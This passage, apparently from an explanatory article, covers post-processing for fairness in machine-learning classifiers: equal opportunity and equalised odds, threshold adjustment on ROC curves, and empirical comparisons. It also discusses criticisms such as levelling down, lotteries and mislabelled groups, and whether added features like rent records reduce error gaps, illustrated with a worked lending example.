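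The lender could instead lower Blue's rate to Green's 0.6 by refusing a quarter of Blue applicants with good records. This would produce 675 errors and help nobody. A shared rate of 0.9 would produce 825 errors. In general, as the shared rate grows, the loss falls to a minimum, which may span a range of rates, and then rises. A computer can therefore find the minimum by comparing the loss at two rates, discarding the part of the range beyond the worse one, and repeating.

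| | Original rule | Equal opportunity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, good record: accepted | all | all | two thirds |
| Blue, poor record: accepted | none | none | one third |
| Green, good record: accepted | all | all | all |
| Green, poor record: accepted | none | half | none |
| Blue (FPR, TPR) | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| Green (FPR, TPR) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.7, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.6) |
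| Errors | 600 | 650 | 800 |

Under equal opportunity, the lender bears the extra cost because it makes more bad loans. Under equalised odds, Blue repayers bear much of the burden because the lender refuses 200 of them instead of 100.

### Scores with many values

A score with hundreds of values gives the lender more options than a single yes or no, because the lender can set a separate threshold for each group.

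Equal opportunity usually requires only a change of threshold. If the score is fine-grained enough, the lender can lower Green's threshold until the true positive rates match, without a lottery. The lender in the example needs a lottery only because its records take two values, so no threshold on Green's curve falls between 0.6 and 0.8.

Equalised odds is harder to meet, because one threshold per group puts both groups at the same point only where their curves meet. The curves may meet only at the corners, where the lender refuses or accepts everyone, so the lender again has to use chance. Hardt and colleagues show that two thresholds for a group are enough to reach any point between its curve and the diagonal. The lender accepts everyone above the higher threshold, refuses everyone below the lower one, and accepts people in between with a fixed probability.

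Fairlearn, a free software toolkit that includes the method, applies it to a model that uses the hospital records of people with diabetes to predict whether a patient will return. To give women and men equal true positive rates, the software predicts a return for every woman who scores above 0.110 and, randomly, for about 37% of women who score between 0.096 and 0.110. For men, it predicts a return for everyone who scores above 0.104 and for 0.2% of those who score between 0.099 and 0.104, so the rule for men involves almost no chance.

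To equalise odds across racial groups, the software ignores some patients' scores and instead predicts a return at random, with a probability of 51.1%. It does this for about 45% of Asian patients, whose ROC curve is above the others, and for 31% of Hispanic, 11% of African American and 7% of white patients. Fairlearn's guide describes this as pulling the higher curve towards the diagonal, and cautions that it can make results worse for one group without improving them for another.

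### Why the lowest curve decides

At a false positive rate of 0.2, a score may let the lender accept 70% of one group's repayers but only 50% of another's. If both groups must have the same true and false positive rates, the lender can accept at most 50% of each group's repayers at that false positive rate. It can always lower the better-predicted group's true positive rate by randomizing some decisions, but it cannot raise the other group's above that group's ROC curve.

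The same holds at every false positive rate, so the best curve available under equalised odds follows whichever group's curve is lowest at each point. (Any dents in the groups' curves are first filled with straight lines, which is possible by choosing at random between two thresholds.) If the curves cross, one group sets the limit at low false positive rates and another at high ones. Green's curve is below Blue's throughout, so Green sets the limit everywhere. Better data on Green applicants would therefore help a lender bound by equalised odds with both groups, while better data on Blue applicants would not help it at all. Hardt and colleagues see this as an incentive to predict well for everybody.

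The same method works for more than two groups, and each added group either shrinks the shared region or leaves it unchanged. Cruz and Hardt note that exact equality may require the lender to randomise decisions in every group but one.

### When the adjustment is the best anyone can do

Hardt and colleagues prove that a lender can do as well by repairing a model's output as by building fairness into the model from the start, provided the score is the best possible one. Such a score gives each person the share of people with the same features and group who repay. Some predictor derived from it then has an expected loss no higher than that of any other rule that meets the criterion, including rules that use every feature.

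Any rule that uses all the features and satisfies equalised odds can be replaced by one that uses only the best possible score and the group. For a Green applicant with a score of 0.6, the new rule picks a random Green person with that score and makes the decision the old rule would have made for that person. The two rules therefore accept the same share of people at each score in each group. People with the same score also repay at the same rate whatever their other features, because the best possible score already contains everything the features reveal about repayment. So the two rules accept the same number of repayers and the same number of defaulters in each group, which means the new rule also satisfies equalised odds and has the same expected loss.

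The argument never uses the details of equalised odds. It works for every oblivious criterion, demographic parity included.

The lender's scores of 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 are the best possible for a record that is either good or poor. So no training method can satisfy equalised odds with fewer than 800 errors as long as the lender knows only the record and the group.

Real scores fall short of the best possible one, and a second theorem limits what that costs. Let *d* be the largest gap between the real score and the best one in the share of people above a threshold, over all thresholds and all four combinations of group and outcome. Then the rule that the lender derives from the real score satisfies

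expected cost ≤ lowest possible cost + 2√2 × *d*,

where the lowest possible cost is that of the best rule meeting the same criterion. If every mistake costs 1 and *d* is 0.01, the lender makes at most about 28 more mistakes per 1,000 applicants than the best rule would.

The proof uses the ROC plot. At any threshold, the real score's true and false positive rates each differ from the best score's by at most *d*, so every point on the best curve is within √2 × *d* of a point on the real curve. Both groups can reach the ideal point with the best score. With the real score, each group can reach a point near it, but the two points may be different. If one line runs from (0, 0) to one of these points and another runs from the second point to (1, 1), each group can reach every point on its own line. Both groups can therefore reach the point where the lines cross, which is at most 2*d* from the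 ideal point. If the lines don't cross, both groups can already reach one of the two points. The loss changes linearly across the plot, at a rate of at most √2, which gives the bound.

Hardt and colleagues note that a rule can be close to the best one that meets the criterion and still be poor, because the features may be poor. They recommend better features and more data where possible, and post-processing only where they are not.

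### The cost for a lender using real credit scores

Hardt and colleagues used American credit scores from 2003 to measure how the criteria affect a lender's profit. They assumed that the lender breaks even on people with an 82% chance of not defaulting, and calculated the profit from lending to Asian, Black, Hispanic and white borrowers under five policies.

The most profitable policy sets a separate threshold for each group, at the score where 82% of that group's members don't default. Its profit is the 100% baseline.

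| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Ignoring race costs the lender almost nothing, which suggests that the score already contains most of the predictive information race could add. With a single threshold, Black people who would not default qualify for loans less often than others who would not default, while under demographic parity they qualify more often.

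Equal opportunity costs the lender 7.2% of the profit, equalised odds 19.8% and demographic parity 30.2%. Under equal opportunity, the lender can still use the score's greater accuracy for white borrowers to turn away white defaulters. Equalised odds costs more because the lender has to classify every group as badly as the one that the score predicts worst. The lender also lends more cautiously under equalised odds, so people in every group who would repay find it slightly harder to get a loan.

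As a side effect of equal opportunity, minority borrowers who will default get loans more easily than white borrowers who will default. The same effect appears among the Green applicants.

These percentages describe a hypothetical lender's profits. They count a default on any account, whereas the chance of defaulting on one particular new loan was only about 2% at the cutoff. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure because it separates equalised odds from equal opportunity more clearly. They also had to use the existing score, so the figures show how much adjusting it reduces profit. Adjusting a more accurate score would have reduced profit less.

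### Testing it against more elaborate methods

After 2016, researchers published hundreds of papers that claimed to improve on post-processing. Some proposed altering the training data and others building the criterion into training. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested these claims by training about 11,000 models on six datasets. Most of the datasets came from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and the tasks included predicting income and health insurance coverage.

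They argue that earlier comparisons had two flaws. Researchers usually made post-processing remove the gap in error rates entirely, while many other methods only narrow it, so post-processing was held to a stricter standard. Researchers also often started from different underlying models, so a method could do better because its model was better, not because it was a better way of reaching fairness.

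To fix the second problem, Cruz and Hardt reversed the adjustment. They took a model trained to be fair and chose the group thresholds that made it as accurate as possible, without imposing any criterion, to measure how accurate its underlying score was. They then post-processed the most accurate model on each dataset to every level of tolerance. At each level, it matched or beat everything else they tested, within the margin of statistical error. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate score came from a method designed for fairness. Such methods can be useful, but apparently because they sometimes find a better score.

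One of the two researchers also invented post-processing, but they published their code and all their results. A more serious limitation is that they used only tabular data. Common algorithms probably come close to the best possible score on such data, as the near-optimality theorem requires. Results may differ for images and text, and other researchers had already constructed artificial cases in which post-processing does badly.

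### What researchers have added since

Cruz and Hardt also extended the method by replacing exact equality with a tolerance. If the lender allows gaps of up to 0.05 in both rates, Green stays at (0.4, 0.6) and Blue can move to (0.35, 0.65). The errors fall from 800 to 750. Each further 0.01 of tolerance removes ten more errors, until the original rule passes at 0.2. With a finer score, a small tolerance may remove the need for lotteries, as in one of their examples. Fairlearn added a tolerance in version 0.13, though not yet for equalised odds.

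*FROC* (Vummintala, Das and Gujar, 2024) limits how far apart the groups' ROC curves can be along their whole length, so that a lender can choose its threshold later. On census income data, the method reduced the largest gap between the curves for men and women from 0.08 to at most 0.05 and lost less than 0.1% of accuracy.

Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, also start from the region that each group can reach, but look for points that satisfy demographic parity, equalised odds and equal reliability of positive predictions at once, each within 0.05. When base rates differ, this is possible only because of the tolerance. If no rule meets the limits, their method loosens them as little as possible.

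Meeting the criteria lowered accuracy from 68% to 61% on the COMPAS data and from 79% to 69% on census income data. Even a rule chosen with full knowledge of the test data reached only 62% and 69%, so most of the loss comes from the criteria rather than the method. A competing method that aimed only at equalised odds lost about one percentage point of accuracy on each dataset, although on COMPAS it left a gap of 0.09 in true positive rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) combines criteria differently. It first equalises error rates with lotteries, as Hardt and colleagues do, and then changes the stakes of the decision so that people behave differently and accepted applicants are equally reliable in every group.

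The original method needs to know each person's group. Recent versions can use an estimate instead. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, derived the best rule for decisions with more than two possible outcomes. It adds a correction to the probability of each outcome and picks the outcome with the highest total. For demographic parity, the correction for outcome *i* is the sum, over all groups *a*, of

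λ × (1 − person's chance of belonging to *a* / share of *a* in the population),

where λ is a weight that the method sets for each pair of outcome and group. Someone whose features reveal nothing about their group gets no correction. The more strongly the features point to one group, the larger the correction can be. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) uses estimated membership in a similar way to move the threshold for each person when there are several protected attributes, such as race and sex. In both cases the lender still needs data on groups to build the rule.

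All these methods rely on error rates estimated from a sample. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested Fairlearn's version in eight evaluations, from criminal justice and lending to education. It narrowed the disparity in 9 of the 14 cases where acceptance rates had differed by more than 20 percentage points, but worsened it in three of the four cases that started with a difference below five points. Narla had set the thresholds on the same data that trained the models. A model usually looks more accurate on the people it learned from than on new ones, so thresholds that equalise its error rates on the training data can fail to equalise them for new people. In each of the five large-disparity cases where the method failed, the result reversed when Narla either set the thresholds on separate data or left out very small groups.

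## Where post-processing falls short

The lender's corrected rule is the best its records allow, but only because the lender began with the best possible score. Post-processing cannot recover information that the model discarded, and it carries over any mistakes in the data.

### When the model has discarded useful information

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar et al., 2017) gives an example in which the method reduces a 90% accurate classifier to random guessing. Nathan Srebro, who co-wrote the paper, had also helped invent the method.

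Their example has an error parameter, set here to 0.1. Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants would repay and 500 would default. The Red group includes 450 of the repayers, and the Grey group includes 450 of the defaulters, so group membership predicts repayment with 10% error. The lender also knows who has a steady job. In both groups, 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters have one, so this feature predicts repayment with 20% error.

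| | Would repay | Would default | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, steady job | 360 | 10 | 97% |
| Red, no steady job | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| Grey, steady job | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| Grey, no steady job | 10 | 360 | 3% |

A classifier trained to make as few errors as possible accepts every Red applicant and refuses every Grey one, which results in 100 errors. Having a steady job doesn't change the decision, because most Red applicants without one still repay and most Grey applicants with one still default.

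Now the lender corrects it to satisfy equalised odds. Every Red applicant has the same output, so the lender has to give them all the same chance of acceptance, and the same goes for Grey applicants. Each group's true and false positive rates then both equal its chance of acceptance, so equalised odds requires the two groups to have the same chance. Whatever that chance is, the lender makes 500 errors on average. If it accepted everyone with a steady job instead, it would make 200 errors and satisfy equalised odds without any correction.

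The lender can avoid this by keeping the full score (the last column of the table) instead of a yes or no. It can then accept Red applicants who score above 80% and Grey applicants who score above 20%, who are exactly the people with steady jobs. Hardt and colleagues assume a score of this kind when they prove that post-processing is nearly optimal, but a lender that buys only yes-or-no recommendations from a vendor doesn't have one.

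Even a score can leave information out. If the lender wants a very simple model that uses only one feature, the most accurate choice is group membership, so the model again ignores jobs. Woodworth and colleagues measured error as the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. The corrected model's error is 0.25, the same as always guessing 50%. A model that used only jobs would have an error of 0.16.

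They therefore recommend limiting the gap in error rates during training on one half of the data, then post-processing on the other half to shrink any remaining gap. But they also proved that finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable in general, so they suggest a weaker criterion that makes the problem tractable. In their census data, Cruz and Hardt found no sign of cases where post-processing falls short.

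### Levelling down

When the lender adopts equalised odds, it refuses twice as many Blue repayers as before and accepts no more Green ones. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, and they object to it most strongly in medicine. Suppose a system for predicting lung cancer misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The hospital can reclassify some uncertain Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains when the extra scans become too many, the hospital can close it only by reclassifying some white patients as low risk. Some of those white patients will then develop cancer without follow-up care, and no Black patient will be better off.

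Post-processing often raises one group's rate part of the way and lowers the other's to meet it, because researchers usually look for the most accurate rule that makes the groups' rates equal. Changing decisions about people near the threshold reduces accuracy the least, and both groups include such people.

Under equal opportunity, the lender narrowly avoids levelling down. Raising Green's true positive rate to 0.8 adds 50 errors, and lowering Blue's to 0.6 adds 75. But if the lender considered a default 1.2 times as bad as a wrong refusal, raising Green's rate would be as bad as 80 wrong refusals, and lowering Blue's as bad as 70. The best rule by that measure would turn away a quarter of the Blue applicants with good records and do nothing for Green applicants.

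Mittelstadt and colleagues ran an introductory example from Fairlearn on census income data and one from a similar IBM toolkit on German credit data. In both, the gap narrowed partly because the better-off group did worse. Fairlearn's example retrained the model under a constraint and IBM's reweighted the training cases, so neither used post-processing. Levelling down is therefore a problem with requiring equality, whichever method a lender uses to reach it. Standard reports don't show it because they give only the gap between groups, which is zero whether both have a true positive rate of 0.8 or 0.6.

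One proposal is to set a minimum rate for every group and let any group exceed it. With a minimum true positive rate of 0.8, the lender would accept half of the Green applicants with poor records and keep its decisions about Blue applicants the same, even if defaults were 1.2 times as bad. Somebody still has to decide how high the minimum should be and who pays for it.

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, study a different alternative, which is to make the highest error rate of any group as low as possible. No group can do worse under this criterion than under equal error rates. If some rule gives every group an error rate of 40%, then no group has an error rate above 40% under the minimax rule. Their algorithm trains a model over many rounds, each time giving more weight to the groups with the highest error rates. It then decides each case with a model picked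 at random from all those it has trained.

With more than two groups, several rules may have the same highest group error rate but very different error rates for the other groups. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) resolves this by minimising the highest error rate first, then the second highest, and so on.

The lender's original rule already meets the minimax criterion, because Green's 40% error rate can't fall as long as the records stay the same. Minimax fairness therefore doesn't require raising Blue's 20% error rate and costs the lender nothing, but it leaves the gap as it was. Green repayers are still worse off because the lender has poor information about them.

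### Decisions by lot

Under equalised odds, two Blue applicants with identical records can get different decisions. Worse, someone with an 80% chance of repaying can be refused a loan while someone with a 20% chance gets one, even though the lender can tell them apart.

Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, found similar problems in the American credit scores from 2003, scaled from 0 to 100. To equalise odds, a lender would give white applicants with scores from 25 to just under 50 the same 50% chance of a loan, even though someone at 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default as someone at 49.5. Someone at 24.5 would have no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as someone at 25. Some Black applicants would get a 97.2% chance, which the lender would never offer to a white applicant.

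Their remedy is to let the chance of acceptance rise smoothly between the two thresholds. They tried four kinds of curve on the same data, and the error rates remained almost equal while accuracy changed by less than 0.02 percentage points. Depending on the curve, a white applicant at 49.5 became between 2.6 and 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as one at 25. This answers the complaint that better applicants gain nothing from their higher scores, but two people with the same score can still get different results. The method also requires a score with many values, so it wouldn't help Blue applicants, whose records are only good or poor.

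Random decisions also make a system harder to check. Narla noticed that Fairlearn's post-processing gave different results in otherwise identical runs. This happened because the software randomizes decisions, which can be reproduced only with a fixed random seed. Where a small tolerance removes the need for randomization, it also removes this problem.

### Missing or wrong group data

Post-processing requires a lender to use each applicant's group, which the law may forbid. Diana and colleagues point out that using protected attributes to make predictions is illegal in areas such as credit and insurance. Their minimax algorithm needs group data only for training, which they present as an advantage over methods that treat groups separately.

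Even where the law allows it, the group labels may be wrong. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, studied the case where a lender works out its correction from past cases, some with wrong group labels, but knows each new applicant's group.

Suppose that one in five past borrowers is listed in the wrong group, and that these errors don't depend on a borrower's record or on whether they repaid. The true positive rate then appears to be 0.76 instead of 0.8 for Blue borrowers, and 0.64 instead of 0.6 for Green borrowers. Because the gap looks smaller than it is, the lender corrects too little. It accepts about 77% of Blue applicants with good records and 23% of those with poor ones, whereas with accurate data it would accept 67% and 33%. The real gap in each error rate falls from 0.2 to about 0.06, and the lender makes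 about 738 errors instead of the 800 it would make with accurate data. If half of the labels were wrong, the groups would look identical and the lender would change nothing.

Awasthi and colleagues proved that the correction never widens the gaps if two conditions hold. Among people of the same group and outcome, mistakes in the group labels must be unrelated to the model's prediction. For each outcome, the shares of wrong labels in the two groups must also add up to no more than 100%, with neither group entirely mislabelled. If either condition fails, the correction can widen the gaps.

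The condition on unrelated mistakes seems plausible if a lender guesses race from surnames and predicts repayment from income, but less so if the guess and the score both use the applicant's postcode. In an experiment with census income data, Awasthi and colleagues introduced wrong labels only for people whose outcome the model had predicted wrongly. The gaps grew sharply even with a moderate number of wrong labels.

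They also tested a more realistic case, using a survey of 1,885 people about their drug use. One model predicted each person's gender from two personality traits and was wrong 40% of the time. A second model predicted who had used a given drug. For amphetamines, correcting the second model's predictions with the predicted genders reduced the gap between men and women in true positive rates from 0.085 to 0.076, and in false positive rates from 0.106 to 0.065. For cannabis, the gap in false positive rates rose from 0.052 to 0.073. They attribute this increase to the small sample.

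These results help an employer that has unreliable historical data but can verify an applicant's gender. They don't cover a lender that must guess each new applicant's group.

### Biased outcomes in the records

Equalised odds compares people with the same recorded outcome, so it is only as reliable as those records. Suppose a collection agency wrongly reported defaults for 100 Green borrowers who had poor credit records but repaid. The data would then contain 400 Green repayers, 300 of them with good credit records, so the group's true positive rate would appear to be 0.75 when it is really 0.6. On these data, the lender's cheapest way to satisfy equal opportunity is to refuse one in sixteen Blue applicants with good credit records. An audit would find a rate of 0.75 in both groups, although no Green applicant would have gained anything.

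*A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) describes a hospital that wants to choose patients fairly for a special treatment. The hospital doesn't know how much each patient needs the treatment, so it trains its model on health spending. Members of some minority groups have had less access to care, so their spending understates their need. The model can satisfy equalised odds even though the minority patients it selects are sicker than the others.

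Requiring equal error rates can undo a bias in the data. Blum and Stangl proved this for data in which some of a minority group's positive cases are missing at random. If the groups have equal base rates and the outcomes aren't too noisy, the most accurate rule that satisfies equalised odds on the incomplete data is also the most accurate on the complete data.

The proof assumes unlimited data, so Akpinar and colleagues used simulations to see how much is needed. They trained a model with only seven parameters under an equalised odds constraint. With 300 training cases, it agreed with the best possible classifier on 84% of new cases. With 3,000 cases, agreement rose to 94%, but an unconstrained model was closer to the best classifier when no more than a fifth of the minority group's positive cases were missing. With 30,000 cases, the constrained model reached 98%. Akpinar and colleagues report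 very similar results for post-processing.

Post-processing fails when base rates differ, because the best classifier then violates equalised odds. It also fails when the outcome data contain more errors for one group than for the other.

### Comparisons with other methods

Because of these limits, a lender could decide to retrain its model instead. In the comparison by Cruz and Hardt, retraining brought no advantage over adjusting the thresholds of the most accurate model. They tested four standard algorithms, alone and in 20 combinations with five fairness methods. For each dataset, they trained 50 versions of every combination with randomly chosen settings. The five census datasets contained between 0.6 and 2.3 million people each. Cruz and Hardt measured the results on people whose data they had not used to train the models or choose the thresholds.

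When Cruz and Hardt predicted income, the most accurate classifier had a gap in error rates of 0.38 across four racial groups, and of 0.16 when they included only Black and white people. Their finding held in both versions. One of the stronger competing methods took about ten times as long to train as the algorithm it was built on. Methods that alter the data before training generally lost too much accuracy for the fairness they gained. Cruz and Hardt take equal error rates as the goal, so their results don't resolve the objections about levelling down or biased outcomes.

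*Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested fairness methods on models trained with synthetic data, which imitates real records while limiting what anyone can learn about a particular person. Post-processing reduced the gaps between groups most reliably, although a variant designed to preserve calibration gave erratic results. Zhang and colleagues retrained a model until its gap was fairly small and then post-processed it. The results usually fell between those of retraining alone and post-processing alone. Zhang and colleagues also note that post-processing does not remove any bias in a model's internal representation of people.

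Some researchers still favour retraining. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), an overview of the field, repeats the view that building fairness into training typically gives the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because the model learns both at once. The Red and Grey groups example shows how this can be true when a model discards useful information. When the data are tabular and the score is good, Cruz and Hardt's experiments are stronger evidence than this general argument.

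Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) provided a more practical test in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied four problems in which an organisation can help only a limited number of people or projects, working with public agencies on the first three in the table and using public data for the fourth.

| Place or organisation | What the model predicts | Groups compared |
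|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | who will be booked into jail within a year, to offer mental health support | race and ethnicity |
| San Jose, California | which housing has serious safety violations | richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| El Salvador | which students will drop out of school | students who are old for their grade and others |
| DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding charity | which school projects will go unfunded | schools with more and less poverty |

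In these cases the true positive rate is the share of people in need whom the programme reaches. Without correction, the rate was 50% higher for white than for non-white people in Johnson County, and the gap in El Salvador was as large as 250%. Rodolfa and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group and kept the total number selected the same. They chose the thresholds on data from one period and tested them on a later one, as an agency would have to do.

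The gaps between groups shrank substantially, and the share of selected cases that needed help changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four problems. In Johnson County, the model had reached white people in need at a rate 40% to 100% higher than the rate for Black people in need, and the correction made the rates nearly equal. Every place taken from one group went to someone in another, so this isn't levelling down.

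In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) compared these thresholds with other methods on the same four problems. Removing the protected attribute from the data narrowed the gap somewhat in two problems, had no effect in San Jose and slightly widened the gap in Johnson County. Rebalancing the training data and adding a fairness constraint to training worked only in some cases. Choosing the fairest of many trained models usually reduced accuracy considerably. Only the methods with separate thresholds removed the gaps consistently, and they did so without an appreciable loss of accuracy. The team was testing its own approach, but it published its code, and anyone can repeat the crowdfunding analysis.

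The programmes that Rodolfa and colleagues studied selected only people with high scores, so many people on both sides of the cutoff were in need, and moving it a little mostly replaced one person in need with another. The researchers expect corrections to reduce accuracy more where an organisation selects a larger share of people, or where the features predict much less accurately for one group. Both conditions apply to the lender, which accepts half of its applicants and knows much less about Green ones.

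## How an additional feature can reduce a gap in error rates

Post-processing and retraining both leave the lender with the same credit records. The lender could instead ask Green applicants for additional information, such as their rent payment records. If rent payments predict loan repayment well enough, the added information closes the gap between the groups and lowers the lender's errors, whereas post-processing closed the gap by adding errors.

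### What a rent record changes

Suppose 80% of Green repayers and 20% of Green defaulters have a good rent record. Suppose also that, among people with the same outcome, rent records and credit records are unrelated. Of the 500 Green repayers, 300 have a good credit record, and 80% of those, or 240, also have a good rent record. The other counts are calculated the same way.

| Credit record | Rent record | Would repay | Would default | Likelihood ratio | Chance of repaying |
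|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 240 | 40 | 6 | 86% |
| Poor | Good | 160 | 60 | 2.67 | 73% |
| Good | Poor | 60 | 160 | 0.375 | 27% |
| Poor | Poor | 40 | 240 | 0.167 | 14% |

The likelihood ratio is how common a pair of records is among repayers divided by how common it is among defaulters. Among repayers, 48% have two good records, compared with 8% of defaulters, so the ratio is 6. This is the product of the ratios for the separate records, 1.5 for a good credit record and 4 for a good rent record. Since half of Green applicants would repay, a lender that considers both mistakes equally bad should accept any Green applicant with a ratio above 1.

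The best rule for Green applicants now accepts exactly those with a good rent record. A good credit record raises the odds of repayment by half, while a poor rent record divides them by four, so the credit record can never change the decision. The rule accepts 400 of the 500 repayers and 100 of the 500 defaulters, which reduces Green errors from 400 to 200. Green moves to (0.2, 0.8) on the ROC plot, where Blue already is. The lender now satisfies equalised odds without any correction and makes 400 errors in total, compared with 600 under its original rule and 800 after post-processing.

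The lender now refuses 60 Green repayers it used to accept, who have a good credit record but a poor rent record. It also lends to another 160 repayers it used to refuse.

Rent records also make a single threshold less harsh for Green applicants. A lender that requires a 70% chance of repayment would refuse all of them if it knew only their credit records. If it also knows their rent records, it can accept the 500 with good ones, whose chances are 73% or 86%.

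The rule uses only one of the two records, so the fall to 200 errors does not depend on the assumption that they are unrelated. If they were related, the best rule using both might make fewer than 200 errors, but could not make more.

### Noise, bias and variance

The rent record works because the gap between Blue and Green came entirely from noise. Other gaps come partly or wholly from variance, which a limited sample causes, or from bias, which an inflexible model causes. Chen and colleagues showed that a group's error is the sum of the three, so

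gap in error rates = | gap in noise + gap in bias + gap in variance |.

The same equation holds for gaps in true or false positive rates. For yes-or-no decisions, its terms are weighted because a prediction that differs from the best one will sometimes be correct by chance.

Data on more people reduces variance, and new features reduce noise. Reducing bias requires a more flexible model. For example, if the lender has rent records but its software can read only credit records, it makes 200 more errors on Green applicants than it needs to, no matter how many past borrowers it has data on.

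Chen and colleagues also proved that if two groups differ in noise, no model can equalise their expected errors without more information or added bias or variance. The best possible model has no bias or variance, so the gap in its errors equals the gap in noise. To equalise the errors, differences in bias or variance have to offset the gap in noise. The lender did this when it post-processed its decisions with lotteries, which raised Blue errors from 200 to 400. The 200 added errors equal the gap in noise.

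Like Hardt and colleagues, Chen and colleagues would use post-processing only when nothing more can be measured. They consider randomised corrections unethical in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is.

### What larger samples achieved

In 2018, Chen and colleagues used three prediction tasks to test how far larger samples narrow the gaps between groups.

For the first, they used 32,561 American census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Their model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and it did not use sex as a feature. It missed 45% of the women and 39% of the men who earned more than $50,000. Among people who earned $50,000 or less, it wrongly predicted high earnings for 11% of the men and 3% of the women.

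They then repeated the training with samples of different sizes. When the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between men and women in missed high earners shrank by 40%. To estimate what unlimited data would do, they fitted a curve of the form

error = α × *n*^(−β) + δ,

where *n* is the size of the training set and δ is the error that remains however large it gets. They estimated that a gap of 0.04 would remain in missed high earners and one of 0.08 in wrong predictions of high earnings. The first is about a third smaller than the gap in the full data, and the second is no smaller at all. Noise may not explain all of what remains, since δ also includes any bias in the model.

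Measuring noise directly is harder. One method, which checks how often similar people have different outcomes, estimated it at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. A second gave only upper limits, 29% for men and 13% for women. A third gave upper limits of 4.0% and 2.7%, and its ranges for men and women overlapped. Because the estimates differ so much, they can show at most that men's incomes are noisier.

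About 30% of the men earned over $50,000, but only 10% of the women did. Guessing "no" for everyone, with no information about them, would therefore be wrong for about 30% of men and 10% of women. Lower noise for women may mean that high earnings were rare among them, rather than that the census data were more informative about them.

The second task was to predict which intensive care patients would die in hospital, using the notes that staff at a Boston hospital wrote during the first 48 hours. The data covered 25,879 patients in five ethnic groups. Base rates did not fully explain the differences in error rates between groups. Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%), but the model's error rates for them were very different. Larger training sets reduced the error for every group and narrowed some of the gaps. But for patients whose notes concerned cancer, the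 error rate ranged from 12% to 30% across groups, and Chen and colleagues estimated that adding patients would not reduce it. They recommended adding features, such as laboratory results and a more detailed medical history.

The third task gave the opposite result. Chen and colleagues predicted the ratings in 13,244 online book reviews from the text of the reviews, 82% of which were about books by men. The average squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. The fitted curves suggested that with unlimited data both errors would fall to almost the same value, about 0.001, so the gap came from the sample and the model rather than from noise. When they added reviews of women's books and kept the number of reviews of men's books fixed, the error for women's books fell far below the error for men's. Adding features reduced both errors but did not narrow the gap.

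These experiments are better evidence for the diagnosis than for adding features as a remedy for noise. Chen and colleagues never collected the laboratory results, and in the one task where they added features, noise did not cause the gap.

*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) examines how the error from fitting a single model to a small sample affects each of two groups. Because the groups share the model, data on either one can benefit both. But the groups' features have different distributions, so the same estimation error can harm one group more than the other. In any particular sample, at most one group can gain from the error, and the other then loses more. A lender that compares models only by how they would perform with unlimited data will overlook these effects.

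### When a new score refines an old one

More information does not always produce better decisions, but Garg, Kim and Reingold (2019), in *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness*, identified a kind of improvement that does, which they call a refinement. A new calibrated score refines an old calibrated score if, among people who had the same old score, the new scores average to that old score.

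The two records together refine the credit record in this sense. Green applicants with a good credit record all used to score 0.6. With the rent record, 280 of them score 0.86 and 220 score 0.27, and their average is still 0.6. Those with a poor credit record used to score 0.4. They now score 0.73 or 0.14, and their average is still 0.4. Adding the rent record therefore separates applicants who used to have the same score.

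Why not simply ask for a score with more information in it? Garg and colleagues measure a calibrated score's information content as

1 − 4 × average of *s* × (1 − *s*),

where *s* is a person's score. The result is 0 if everyone scores 0.5 and 1 if every score is 0 or 1. The Blue score has an information content of 0.36. Green's was 0.04 with the credit record and is 0.38 with both records.

A score with more total information content can still be useless to a particular lender. In one of their examples, half of the applicants would repay. One score gives 40% of applicants a 75% chance of repaying and the rest a 33% chance. Another gives a quarter of them no chance and the rest a 67% chance. The second score has twice the information content because it identifies a quarter of applicants who are certain to default. But a lender that requires a 70% chance could accept 40% of applicants with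 the first score and nobody with the second. The second score does not refine the first, so it can lose information that the lender needs.

Refinements avoid this problem. Garg and colleagues prove that if a lender accepts a fixed share of a group, always taking the highest scores, a refined score gives a true positive rate at least as high as the old score and a false positive rate no higher. Because both scores are calibrated, the expected number of repayers among the people the lender accepts under either score is the sum of their scores. The people accepted under the old score have the same total under the refined one. Choosing the same number of people with the highest refined scores can't lower that total, so the lender can expect to accept at least as many repayers and no more defaulters.

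The lender accepts 500 Green applicants both before and after it sees the rent records, but the total score of those accepted rises from 300 to 400.

### The smallest gap for a given profit

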